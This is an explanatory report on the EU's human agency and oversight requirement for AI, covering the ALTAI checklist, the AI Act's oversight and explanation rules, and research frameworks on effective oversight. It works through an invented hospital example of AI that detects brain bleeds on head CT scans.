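# Human agency and oversight of AI as assessed by safety engineers, human-factors specialists, liability analysts and lawyers

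## The requirement and the four professions that assess it

Human agency and oversight is the first of seven requirements for trustworthy artificial intelligence that a European expert group set out in 2019. Human agency means a person's ability to make their own informed decisions when an AI system plays a part, including the decision to refuse or contest its output. Human oversight is the task of monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. An organisation assigns this task to a person, called the overseer. The European Union has since made human oversight a legal requirement for some systems, so a hospital, an airport or a bank that uses AI may have to show that its overseers are more than a formality, and the evidence it needs depends a good deal on who is assessing it.

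### From guidelines to checklist to law

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body, in June 2018. The group published a first draft of its guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

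Under the first requirement, AI systems "should empower human beings, allowing them to make informed decisions", and should foster their fundamental rights. There must also be proper oversight, which an organisation can arrange in three ways. A human *in the loop* can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human *on the loop* can intervene during the system's design and then monitors its operation. A human *in command* oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, add a case with no human involved, such as a fully automated stretch of a car assembly line.

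The guidelines came with a trial checklist, which organisations tested in the second half of 2019. After that trial and fifty in-depth interviews with companies, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). It puts eleven main questions on the first requirement, six about agency and five about oversight, and nineteen if one counts the follow-ups. Among them, in shortened form:

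- Could people fail to realise that a decision or a piece of advice came from an algorithm?
- Could users come to rely on the system too much, and do procedures exist to prevent it?
- Could the system create attachment, encourage addictive behaviour or manipulate its users?
- Have the humans in the loop, on the loop or in command had specific training in oversight?
- Is there a stop button, or some other way to abort an operation safely?

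The glossary adds, as a rule of thumb, that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and that the less oversight a human can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs.

An organisation can answer most of these questions with a yes or a no, and a yes usually means that a procedure exists. It can answer all eleven without measuring how often overseers notice the system's mistakes. A company could train its staff, install the stop button, answer yes to both questions and still have overseers who let most errors through. The expert group describes ALTAI as a tool for self-assessment and does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements.

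Even deciding who the overseer is can be hard with the list alone. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied the list to a prototype that brakes a car automatically when it detects a pedestrian ahead. They classed it as human-on-the-loop because it takes no input or approval from the driver before it brakes. It also has no procedure for aborting a braking decision in the moment. They concluded that developers most needed training in oversight, since they can study the system's errors afterwards and retrain it. The driver still has to know when the system is working within the conditions it was built for, so they suggested a dashboard light. Some questions, such as those about emotional attachment, did not apply because people do not converse with the system.

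Research has not filled the gap that the checklist leaves. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), researchers have proposed criteria for human agency and oversight but have done little work on how to score it. Kowald and colleagues similarly write that testers can use established metrics for robustness, while assessors of the human-centred requirements must consider ethical, legal and cultural factors. Of the 183 publications in their review, 20 dealt with human agency and oversight, the fewest for any of the six requirements they covered. They did not aim to be exhaustive, so the count is only a rough sign of where researchers have put their effort.

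The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, drew on the guidelines and made human oversight a legal requirement. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), Article 14 requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. Legislators amended the Act in 2026. Parts of it already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

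*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) summarises "high-risk" as a legal category that covers AI that serves as a safety component, AI in products that must pass a third-party assessment under certain EU laws, and uses on a specified list. The Act also distinguishes the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

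### A hospital and its head scans

This report compares the assessments using a single example, a hospital that uses AI to detect bleeding on head scans. The hospital and all its numbers are invented, but the task is real, and Gaube and colleagues also use it to illustrate oversight.

The hospital, as deployer, buys an AI system that reads head CT scans and flags those that seem to show a brain bleed. The system reads 10,000 scans a year, and 1,000 of them do show a bleed.

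| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 950 | 450 | 1,400 |
| AI clears the scan | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The AI is right on 95% of scans with a bleed and 95% of scans without one. A radiologist sees every scan with the AI's result, and is therefore both a user of the system and its overseer in the loop. The managers who decided to buy the system and could withdraw it are in command. The patients are the affected persons, meaning those about whom the hospital uses the output.

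The 450 false alarms take time and cause worry, but each one at least directs the radiologist's attention to a scan. The 50 missed bleeds are harder to deal with. They are scattered among the 8,600 scans that the AI has cleared, one in every 172, or about one a week. To find them, the radiologist has to keep examining cleared scans properly, even though the AI is nearly always right about them.

When the hospital introduced the system, it assumed that its radiologists would catch 90% of the bleeds the system missed. They would then catch 45 of the 50 missed each year, leaving 5 undetected. The hospital later ran its own test and measured a catch rate of 60%. At that rate, the radiologists catch 30 a year and 20 go undetected.

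### Four questions about one radiologist

The expert group did not leave it to any single profession to judge whether the hospital's oversight is good enough. It advised organisations to complete ALTAI with a multidisciplinary team, including people such as AI designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-end staff, compliance officers and managers. Its examples do not include safety engineers or human-factors specialists, although both had been assessing human supervisors of machines for decades before the guidelines appeared. The examples also leave out the people who work out who bears the loss after an accident.

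| Profession | Question | Unit of the answer | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers | How much risk does the human remove? | Harm per year | Failure data, hazard analyses, simulation models |
| Human-factors specialists | Can people do the task? | Human performance, such as the catch rate or reaction time | Trials with real users, task analyses, design reviews |
| Liability analysts | Who pays when it fails? | Responsibility and damages | Contracts, instructions, records of who knew and decided what |
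| Lawyers | Is the legal duty met? | Compliance or breach | Technical documentation, logs, training records, conformity with standards |

A safety engineer sees the radiologist as one safeguard among several that, like a relief valve on a boiler, sometimes fails, and needs to know how often. A radiologist with a catch rate of 90% cuts the number of missed bleeds to a tenth, and one with a catch rate of 60% cuts it to two fifths. The engineer then asks whether 20 unnoticed bleeds a year is tolerable and, if not, what else could reduce the number. Much of the work is finding the possible failures. The methods Stroeve and colleagues list include failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the parts of a system and record how each could fail and what would follow. Another is to simulate the people and machines as interacting agents over many runs and count the accidents.

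Human-factors specialists study how people perform when they work with machines, so the figure of 60% concerns them first, and they would look for its cause. Perhaps the radiologists read too many scans in a shift, or the AI's verdict appears on the screen before they have formed a view. Perhaps the bleeds that the AI misses are faint ones that anybody would miss, in which case more training may achieve little. A written procedure telling radiologists to check carefully is not evidence that they can, so the specialists have to watch radiologists at work or put them through a realistic trial to tell these explanations apart.

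Liability analysts, who may work for an insurer or in a hospital's own risk office, start with a patient harmed by a missed bleed. The patient, the radiologist, the hospital, the provider or one of their insurers will bear the cost. The date of the hospital's test matters as well as its result, because a hospital that measured 60% and changed nothing is in a different position from one that had good reason to believe the figure was 90%. The provider may also be liable. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports legal research which found that the standard of care for AI providers, meaning the level of precaution the law expects of them, includes implementing human oversight. According to the same research, a court could regard a system that makes effective oversight difficult as a defective product. The patient could make that argument if the scanner's software displays its all-clear in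 a way that discourages a second look.

The lawyers in the table are those who advise on regulation or enforce it. They can find a hospital in breach of its duties even if no patient was harmed, and a hospital that complies in full can still lose a patient. They mostly examine documents, since the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include a risk management system, technical documentation and record-keeping. It is hard to decide how much weight to give good documentation when the measured performance is poor.

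Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation may give overseers responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. This ought to worry all four professions. A safety engineer would count such an overseer as a weak safeguard, and a liability analyst may see the same person as a convenient defendant.

Stroeve and colleagues assessed an air-traffic prototype, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, which advises tower controllers at Alicante airport in Spain on the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. The controllers keep full authority and can ignore the advice. The possibility that they follow wrong advice appears under four headings in the assessment. Under safety, controllers may not detect a sequencing error, which could help put two aircraft on the runway at once. Under human factors, they may rely on the system too much. Under responsibility, they may do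 so while remaining responsible for the result. Under liability, they may be liable for an incident that follows bad advice.

Stroeve and colleagues rated safety and human factors as tolerable and perhaps acceptable, but thought responsibility and liability might be unacceptable. They present these ratings as illustrative, and the prototype has not gone into operation, so the ratings are little help in deciding whether Alicante should adopt the system. But they do make it plausible that a design can satisfy its engineers and still leave the person using it badly exposed to liability.

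The ratings also rest on very unequal amounts of work. Stroeve and colleagues roughly estimate that the simulator trials took eight people 90 days. The analysis of responsibility, accountability and liability took two people one day, and its findings on responsibility and accountability relied on an interview with a single company director. In the trials, licensed controllers worked through eight sessions in a full tower simulator. The trials validated objectives that the developers had drawn from the European aviation regulator's guidance, such as clear explanations for each change in the sequence. But even these trials did not establish how often a controller would notice bad advice. To find out, Stroeve and colleagues propose further simulations in which testers deliberately plant wrong advice.

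## What human agency means and whose agency counts

The hospital's catch rate and the trials with planted advice proposed for Alicante both concern oversight. Agency, the other half of the requirement, is harder to assess, partly because the word has several senses and partly because more than one person has a claim to agency.

### Agency, autonomy, control and oversight

Agency concerns informed decisions in which an AI system plays a part. *Autonomy* is a person's wider capacity to run their life by their own values, with or without AI, and respect for it is the ethical principle behind the requirement. Engineers also use "autonomy" to mean how much a machine does unaided, and a car can gain autonomy in this sense while its driver loses the personal kind.

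*Control* is the power to change what a system does. A driver who does not know why the car is slowing down still has control, since they can grab the wheel, but they have little agency because they cannot make an informed decision about whether to do so. A patient who declines to have an AI read a scan has agency but no control over the software. *Oversight* is a task that an organisation assigns to somebody.

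Kowald and colleagues note that people sometimes treat agency and oversight as synonyms. They take agency to be the broad idea that people should control the important parts of their lives, and oversight to be one way to achieve that. They also report a distinction between active and passive agency. People have active agency when they play a critical role in designing or operating a system, and passive agency when they get little explanation from the system or do not know what its interventions may lead to. The radiologist has active agency under this distinction. A patient who has never heard of the AI has passive agency at best, and even that term seems to overstate the patient's control.

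### The user, the overseer and the affected person

Three people can hold agency in relation to the same AI output. The user decides with the AI's help, the overseer may override it, and the affected person lives with the result. The hospital's radiologist is both user and overseer, so those two roles are easy to confuse. If the hospital lets a senior colleague reopen readings, different people hold the two roles, and the senior colleague's power to overrule limits the first radiologist's agency. In a driverless taxi with a remote operator, a different person holds each of the three roles.

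| Holder | Head scan | Driverless taxi | A decision that could be theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Radiologist reading the scan | Passenger | Whether to rely on the AI, or where to go |
| Overseer | The same radiologist, or a senior colleague | Remote operator | Whether to step in |
| Affected person | Patient | Pedestrian | Whether to accept, refuse or contest the AI's part |

Suppose a patient comes in with a headache after a fall. The AI clears the scan, the radiologist agrees, and the patient goes home. The radiologist could have looked again and overridden the AI, but the patient may not have known that software had read the scan. If the hospital raised the share of bleeds it catches from 60% to 90%, it would miss 5 a year instead of 20. That would greatly benefit patients' health without giving them more say in their care.

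To support patients' agency, a hospital would have to tell them that the radiologist uses AI to read scans, let them ask for a reading without it, or give them a way to get a second opinion. Letting patients opt out may limit the radiologist's own agency, because the radiologist would have to read some scans without the AI even if they would prefer to use it.

Kowald and colleagues think agency is probably the hardest part of the requirement to verify, but suggest that an assessor may be able to show that it is absent. For the patient, for example, an assessor need only ask whether they could have known about the AI and done anything about it.

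### Misuse, disuse and the feeling of control

Safety engineers and human-factors specialists tend to consider agency from the user's perspective. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) applied the expert group's checklist to automated vehicles for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They define agency as the feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences, which researchers call the *sense of agency*. This feeling differs from the ability to decide described in the guidelines, since a person can feel more or less in control than they are.

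The feeling matters for safety because it affects how people use a system. *Misuse* here means relying on the system too much. A driver who no longer feels in charge disengages, and may then struggle to take back the wheel. *Disuse* means not using a system that would help. Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite research in which people who more strongly wanted to control the driving were less inclined to use autonomous cars. A safety engineer has to allow for both. In the hospital, a radiologist who accepts every cleared scan without checking it misuses the AI, and one who ignores its flags loses the benefit of the 950 bleeds it finds.

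Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite several experiments which found that the sense of agency falls as automation rises. Engineers grade vehicle automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2 the car assists a driver, who must pay attention throughout. At level 3 a backup driver must take over on request, and at levels 4 and 5 the occupant is a passenger. Fernández Llorca and Gómez count the assisted driver as in the loop, the backup driver as on the loop and the passenger as out of the loop. They want designers to calibrate the sense of agency, adjusting it until neither misuse nor disuse occurs.

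Human-factors specialists can measure it in several ways, none of them very good:

- Questionnaires ask people afterwards how much in control they felt. Individual judgement colours the answers. Fernández Llorca and Gómez think a large enough sample can minimise this, though it would not correct an error that most people share.
- *Intentional binding* relies on the finding that people perceive less time between an action and its consequence when they feel responsible for the consequence. The measurements are noisy.
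- *Sensory attenuation* relies on the finding that a stimulus feels weaker to the person who produced it. It does not suit continuous actions, and driving is mostly continuous.
- Brain recordings have had only limited use so far.

Even a perfect measure of people's sense of agency would not show whether they actually had agency. Fernández Llorca and Gómez mention placebo buttons at pedestrian crossings, which do nothing to the lights but discourage people from crossing improperly by giving them a sense of agency. A safety engineer might be pleased with such a button, but it is hard to count this as agency in the guidelines' sense, because the pedestrian is acting on a false belief. A hospital could similarly give radiologists a "disagree" button that changed nothing in the patient's record, and they might well still report a strong sense of agency on a questionnaire.

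How much control people want also seems to depend on the situation. Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, showed 206 licensed drivers computer-generated scenes from an automated car on a busy highway and on a quiet suburban street. After each scene the drivers chose what they would do, from letting the car continue to taking over. Drivers who trusted the car more on the highway also tended to trust it more in the suburb (correlation 0.58), but the level of automation they accepted in one setting was uncorrelated with the level they accepted in the other (−0.002). If that holds up, a fixed division of control will not suit the same driver in every setting. The analysis is preliminary, though, and the drivers were imagining the situation. The study also measured trust and preferred automation, not the sense of agency.

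### Consent and the injured person's own fault

Pedestrians also have a stake in how the car behaves. At an ordinary crossing they negotiate with the driver through eye contact, and Fernández Llorca and Gómez leave open how an automated car could provide an equivalent. They classify a pedestrian who steps out and makes the car brake as a human on the loop, because the pedestrian has intervened directly in the car's decision. People who know that the car will always stop could abuse this power and hold up traffic.

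This description stretches the idea of oversight a long way, because the pedestrian has no assigned task and may not know the car is automated. But it raises the two questions a liability analyst would ask about an affected person's agency, namely whether the person agreed to the risk and whether they contributed to the harm.

The Joint Research Centre's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) points out that autonomous vehicles can endanger unknown members of the public without their consent. Passengers, by contrast, have at least chosen to get in. Many legal systems also reduce an injured person's compensation if their own carelessness contributed to the accident, so a pedestrian who jumped in front of an autonomous car to make it stop could receive less.

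The hospital patient is closer to the ordinary pedestrian. A patient who agrees to a head scan has not obviously agreed to have an AI read it, especially if nobody mentioned the AI. A patient who ignored clear advice to come back if the headache got worse might have to bear part of the loss, but it would be odd to blame a patient for relying on an all-clear they had no way to question.

The 2021 vehicle assessment, written when the AI Act was still a proposal, found that safety tests lacked scenarios for assessing agency and oversight. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) later examined what the Act implies for automated vehicles and which new test methods these vehicles need. A journal article led by Fernández Llorca (2025) discusses the uncertainty that unpredictable and opaque AI brings to driving systems. The Joint Research Centre's *Autonomous vehicles* (2025) page still lists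 the subject as a research topic.

### Rights under the AI Act

Lawyers treat agency as a matter of rights and prohibitions. Article 5 of the AI Act, in the provisional agreement's wording on Algolia's *Article 5* page, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be likely to.

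An impaired "ability to make an informed decision" is very nearly a loss of agency as the guidelines understand it. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* confirms that no intention to manipulate is required. The ban has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, which adds that each case needs its own assessment.

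The hospital's software would probably not fall under this ban merely because a large green tick makes radiologists less inclined to look again. The tick may be bad design, but that does not necessarily make it a manipulative or deceptive technique. A provider that displayed invented confidence figures to win radiologists' trust would be much more likely to breach the ban.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. For intimate images of adults, lawful use depends on the consent of the person depicted, so the law protects the agency of someone who may never have used the system.

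Article 86 gives affected persons a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which reproduces the amended text, the right arises when:

- a deployer takes a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one in the critical infrastructure category;
- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way; and
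- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not entitle the person to a new decision. (Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately restricts decisions made without any human involvement.)

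Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. Medical devices usually become high-risk through the product laws in Annex I instead, and Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only under those laws. So the hospital's patient may have no right to an explanation under the Act, even though the software is high-risk and the radiologist must oversee it.

The answer could change if the provider also intended the software to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a triage tool that is also a medical device is high-risk by both routes. Two patients with the same missed bleed could therefore have different rights because two providers described their products differently.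 A pedestrian hit by an automated car would also lack the right to an explanation. Under the 2026 regulation, separate vehicle laws are expected to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which include human oversight but not that right.

Providers of some systems used for Annex III purposes can also argue that their systems are not high-risk, for example because they only perform a preparatory task. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, warns that deployers would not have to explain such systems to affected persons. The exemption makes some sense if a human does the real assessment, but affected persons can then have less right to an explanation because the law leaves more of the decision to the user.

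Under the amended timetable, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, with no exception for Article 86. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so people probably cannot rely on the Article 86 right before then. Systems already in use by that date mostly stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

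### Whether oversight secures agency

The expert group put agency and oversight under one heading, and there is a reasonable argument for this. A system that acts alone can make a decision before anyone has thought about it. An overseer can consider circumstances that the system's designers left out and listen to objections. A right to contest a decision does little for people if nobody can change it. Fernández Llorca and Gómez write that oversight helps ensure that automated driving does not undermine human autonomy.

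The argument depends on the overseer using this power on the affected person's behalf. Kowald and colleagues observe that bias is inherent in human behaviour and can enter at every stage of an AI system's life, which includes oversight. Suppose the AI correctly flags a bleed in a patient with a history of heavy drinking. The radiologist believes that such patients exaggerate their symptoms, dismisses the flag and sends the patient home. The radiologist was in the loop and used their own judgment to override the AI, but the patient is worse off than with no overseer.

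The hospital's catch rate would not reveal this, because it counts only the AI's errors, and here the AI was right. If radiologists wrongly dismissed 2% of the 950 correct flags, they would miss 19 bleeds a year, almost as many as the 20 that both they and the AI now miss. Most of that harm could fall on one group of patients. Researchers have examined overseers' own biases in an experiment on hiring and lending decisions.

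A defender of the argument could reply that this is simply bad oversight, and that the hospital should record overrides by patient group or have a second radiologist confirm each dismissed flag. Either measure would make the outcome fairer, but the patient would still have no part in the decision. Even an unprejudiced overseer protects the patient's health, not their agency, unless the patient can find out what happened and raise an objection with someone who is obliged to listen.

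A person's agency can also grow when they have no oversight role. A blind passenger in a fully driverless car does not monitor it and could not take the wheel, but can decide to visit a friend without asking anyone for a lift. The Joint Research Centre's brief lists mobility for people who cannot drive as a possible benefit of these vehicles. Somebody else may still need to oversee the car, at least to protect pedestrians.

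## What human oversight consists of

People use the word "oversight" for activities as different as checking one scan and auditing a year of decisions. Researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law, 29 in all, spent a week in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, working out what oversight should cover. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on the seminar. The seminar also led to the framework that Gaube and colleagues published in 2026.

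### A working definition

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under their definition, overseers intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it.

"Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the task to particular people and trained them for it. A nurse who happens to notice an odd result is not overseeing the AI, even if she saves a patient. The work is also often "distributed" among several people or organisations. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles for an imagined hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse, since each overseer could leave a problem to the other.

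Overseers monitor a system by comparing its behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. To do this, they must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They can intervene by correcting a single output, halting a process, passing a case to someone else or having the system retrained. To intervene, they need authority and skill, and the action must be feasible at the time.

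Oversight is "effective", finally, if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Training courses and stop buttons do not count as effective until they have this result. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways of achieving it, each more demanding than the last:

- *Handover*: the human takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If a scan is too blurred for the AI to process, the radiologist reads it unaided.
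- *Error detection*: the human recognises that an output is wrong and overrides it. The hospital's radiologists do this for 30 of the 50 bleeds that the AI misses each year.
- *Synergy*: the human overrides the AI when it is wrong and follows it when it is right, to the point where the two together do better than either alone.

The hospital could achieve error detection without synergy. The AI alone finds 950 of the 1,000 bleeds, and the radiologists add 30. If they also wrongly dismiss 19 correct flags, the total is 961, which is still more than the AI finds alone. But if the same radiologists used to find 970 before the hospital bought the software, the hospital would now miss more bleeds than it did without the AI, even though its radiologists do correct the AI's errors. A hospital cannot know whether it has synergy if it never measured how well its radiologists perform unaided.

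### Two layers and three time scales

Gaube and colleagues separate the *task layer* from the *oversight layer*. The task layer contains the work, the AI, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people who supervise the task layer, with their own tools, rules and working conditions. In their version of the head-scan example, a senior radiologist audits decisions and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a change in the AI's performance over time. They oversee the radiologists' use of the AI as well as the AI itself.

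The layers consist of roles, so the hospital's radiologist, as both user and overseer, belongs to both.

Overseers in any position repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding whether to act, intervening, and monitoring the effect. Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into three parts and describe how each applies to head scans.

| | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
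|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Radiologists reading scans | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
| What they watch | The AI's output for one patient | Patterns across many patients, such as clusters of overrides | Audit findings, incident reports, use outside the approved purpose |
| What they can do | Override the output, seek a second opinion | Recalibrate the AI, restrict or suspend its use | Require retraining, withdraw certification |
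| When | Continuously | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents | At periodic audits, and after serious incidents |

The names are slightly misleading if read as time scales. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight in general as monitoring the task in real time, but their hospital example relies on audits and notifications. The kinds of oversight differ more clearly in what the overseers have the power to change.

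The systemic layer exists to find faults that don't show in a single case. If the AI tends to miss bleeds on images from one scanner, a radiologist who corrects one such miss will probably think nothing of it, but a safety team comparing a year of corrections might see the pattern. But a log of overrides would contain only the 30 missed bleeds that radiologists caught, not the other 20. If those 20 are mostly of one kind, such as very faint bleeds, the log will make the AI look better at detecting that kind than it is. To find them, the team would need another source, such as records of patients who come back with worse symptoms.

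### Four conditions an overseer must meet

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the person instead of the organisation. It also treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and it sets out four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet to be effective. A working group at Dagstuhl adopted these conditions.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. If a worker sees a factory robot swing towards a colleague and immediately hits the stop button, but the button is broken, she lacks the causal power to stop the robot even though she knows what to do and wants to do it.

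*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would help. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, where the alarm system, which did not use AI, sent the monitoring office a message that did not specify where the fire was. A guard went to check but climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the system first detected the fire. Other things went wrong too, including poor training, but even a willing and able guard could do little without knowing where the fire was.

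*Self-control* is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. A badly designed job can deprive even a disciplined person of it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles when so little happens that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders.

*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could use the role's powers to push down applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly. Less dramatic conflicts are probably more common. For example, a recruiter who must both pick the best candidate for a post and check the AI for unfairness may find that the second duty interferes with the first.

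Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) together amount to moral responsibility. On their account, an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions, and someone who lacked any of the three was not morally responsible for the failure, regardless of their job description. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a legal test.

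An experiment suggests that people's own sense of responsibility roughly follows these lines. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them selectable. People with a single option felt less responsible for a crash, less knowledgeable and less causally involved than the others did. They also made better decisions, because the AI always left the right action selectable in the first nine rounds.

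Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. This is a little worrying, because a designer could make overseers feel responsible by adding a second option that achieves nothing, a danger Faas and colleagues also raise. The participants were not experts and no real drone was involved, so the experiment is better evidence of how choice affects feelings than of how professionals would perform.

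Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the four conditions vague about how much power or knowledge is sufficient, and they do not specify how effective oversight must be. The hospital therefore cannot use the conditions to decide whether a catch rate of 60% is acceptable. The conditions are more useful for sorting the possible causes of that rate. The radiologists lack epistemic access if the bleeds are too faint to see, self-control if they are exhausted after too many scans, and causal power if the software sends its all-clear to the ward before they have looked.

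### Gates and switches

The European expert group's phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how closely a human takes part. Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) proposes asking instead what happens if the human does nothing.

A human is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A human is *corrective* if the process produces a decision by default but they can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch, and use the familiar terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" for them in this stricter sense. On one widely cited scale of automation, the human's role changes from constitutive to corrective between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

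When the human is absent or overwhelmed, a process with a gate stops, while one with a switch continues unchecked. Whether the gate is safer depends on whether waiting is harmless. If a hospital can't release a report without a radiologist's signature, and the only radiologist on duty is busy, a patient with a bleed waits for treatment.

Baum and Laux divide the corrective role by timing. A *synchronous* overseer can intervene before an output takes effect. An *asynchronous* overseer reviews past decisions and changes how the system will behave in future. An *anticipatory* overseer sets limits before the system runs and revises them from experience. A driver cannot correct emergency braking that is over in a fraction of a second, but might be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

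They also claim that oversight is always corrective. They define an overseer as someone whom an organisation has systematically prepared to monitor a system and intervene, and who is in a position to substantially reduce the risk by doing so. Supplying a necessary signature is a different function, which someone can perform without monitoring anything.

A person who reads every output carefully before approving it does reduce risk. Baum and Laux can accept this because they allow one person to be both an overseer and part of the process. The hospital's radiologist is part of the process when she signs the diagnosis, which does not exist until she makes it. She also acts as an overseer when she carefully reads the AI's flag, which appears without her. Baum and Laux think combining the roles creates conflicts of interest and increases the danger of automation bias, the tendency to follow the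 AI without enough checking. Where a hospital cannot avoid combining them, they recommend adding an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level, or designing the software to show where the user's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

### Counting the questions the machine asks

Chiodo and colleagues classify human involvement using the *oracle machine*, a mathematical model from the theory of computation in which a program can pause, ask an outside source called the oracle a question, and continue with the answer. In their account, the human is the oracle. A question is a *real query* if different answers can lead to different outputs. The human may also stop the program, so that it produces no output, but this power does not make a query real.

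Write *x* for the input and *f* for the human's way of answering questions. There are then three main set-ups:

- In *trivial monitoring* the program asks no real queries. It computes some result *g(x)* that does not depend on *f*, and the human can only let it finish or stop it.
- In an *endpoint action* the program asks exactly one real query, at the end. It prepares some material *w(x)*, and the output is the human's response to it, *f(w(x))*. Computer scientists call this a many-one reduction.
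- In *involved interaction* the program asks a question, uses the answer to work out the next one, and so on, with no limit fixed in advance. The output can depend on the whole exchange. This is a Turing reduction.

A route planner can work in all three ways. It can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. The driver can also tell it that she wants to visit her sister, and it may suggest the train after asking about dates and luggage.

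The hospital's set-up is an endpoint action because the radiologist decides on the diagnosis after the AI has finished its analysis. It would become involved interaction if she could keep marking suspicious areas for the AI to analyse again until she was satisfied.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where it is possible, because the human can contribute more knowledge and has more chances to notice that something is wrong. They acknowledge that people may tire or accumulate biases over a long exchange, and that it becomes harder to work out afterwards whose contribution caused a mistake. A liability analyst would find a single decision at the end much easier to trace.

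The mathematics also doesn't account for what people can practically do. Twenty yes-or-no questions in a row are computationally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ options, but nobody could use a list of more than a million entries. The term "trivial" describes only the human's effect on the computation, so a worker who can only stop a robot is a trivial monitor even though stopping it may save a colleague's life.

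### Four hard cases

| Overseer | Gate or switch | Formal type | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who approves every output | Gate | Trivial monitoring, or endpoint action if the clerk can decide the case differently | May not be checking |
| Remote supervisor of twenty vehicles | Gate for a vehicle waiting for advice, switch for the others | Depends on what the vehicle asks | Relies on vehicles to ask for help |
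| Monthly auditor | Switch, for future decisions only | No human involved in the decisions under review | Comes too late for the people already affected |
| Engineer who can only switch the system off | Switch | Trivial monitoring | Stopping may be unsafe or too costly |

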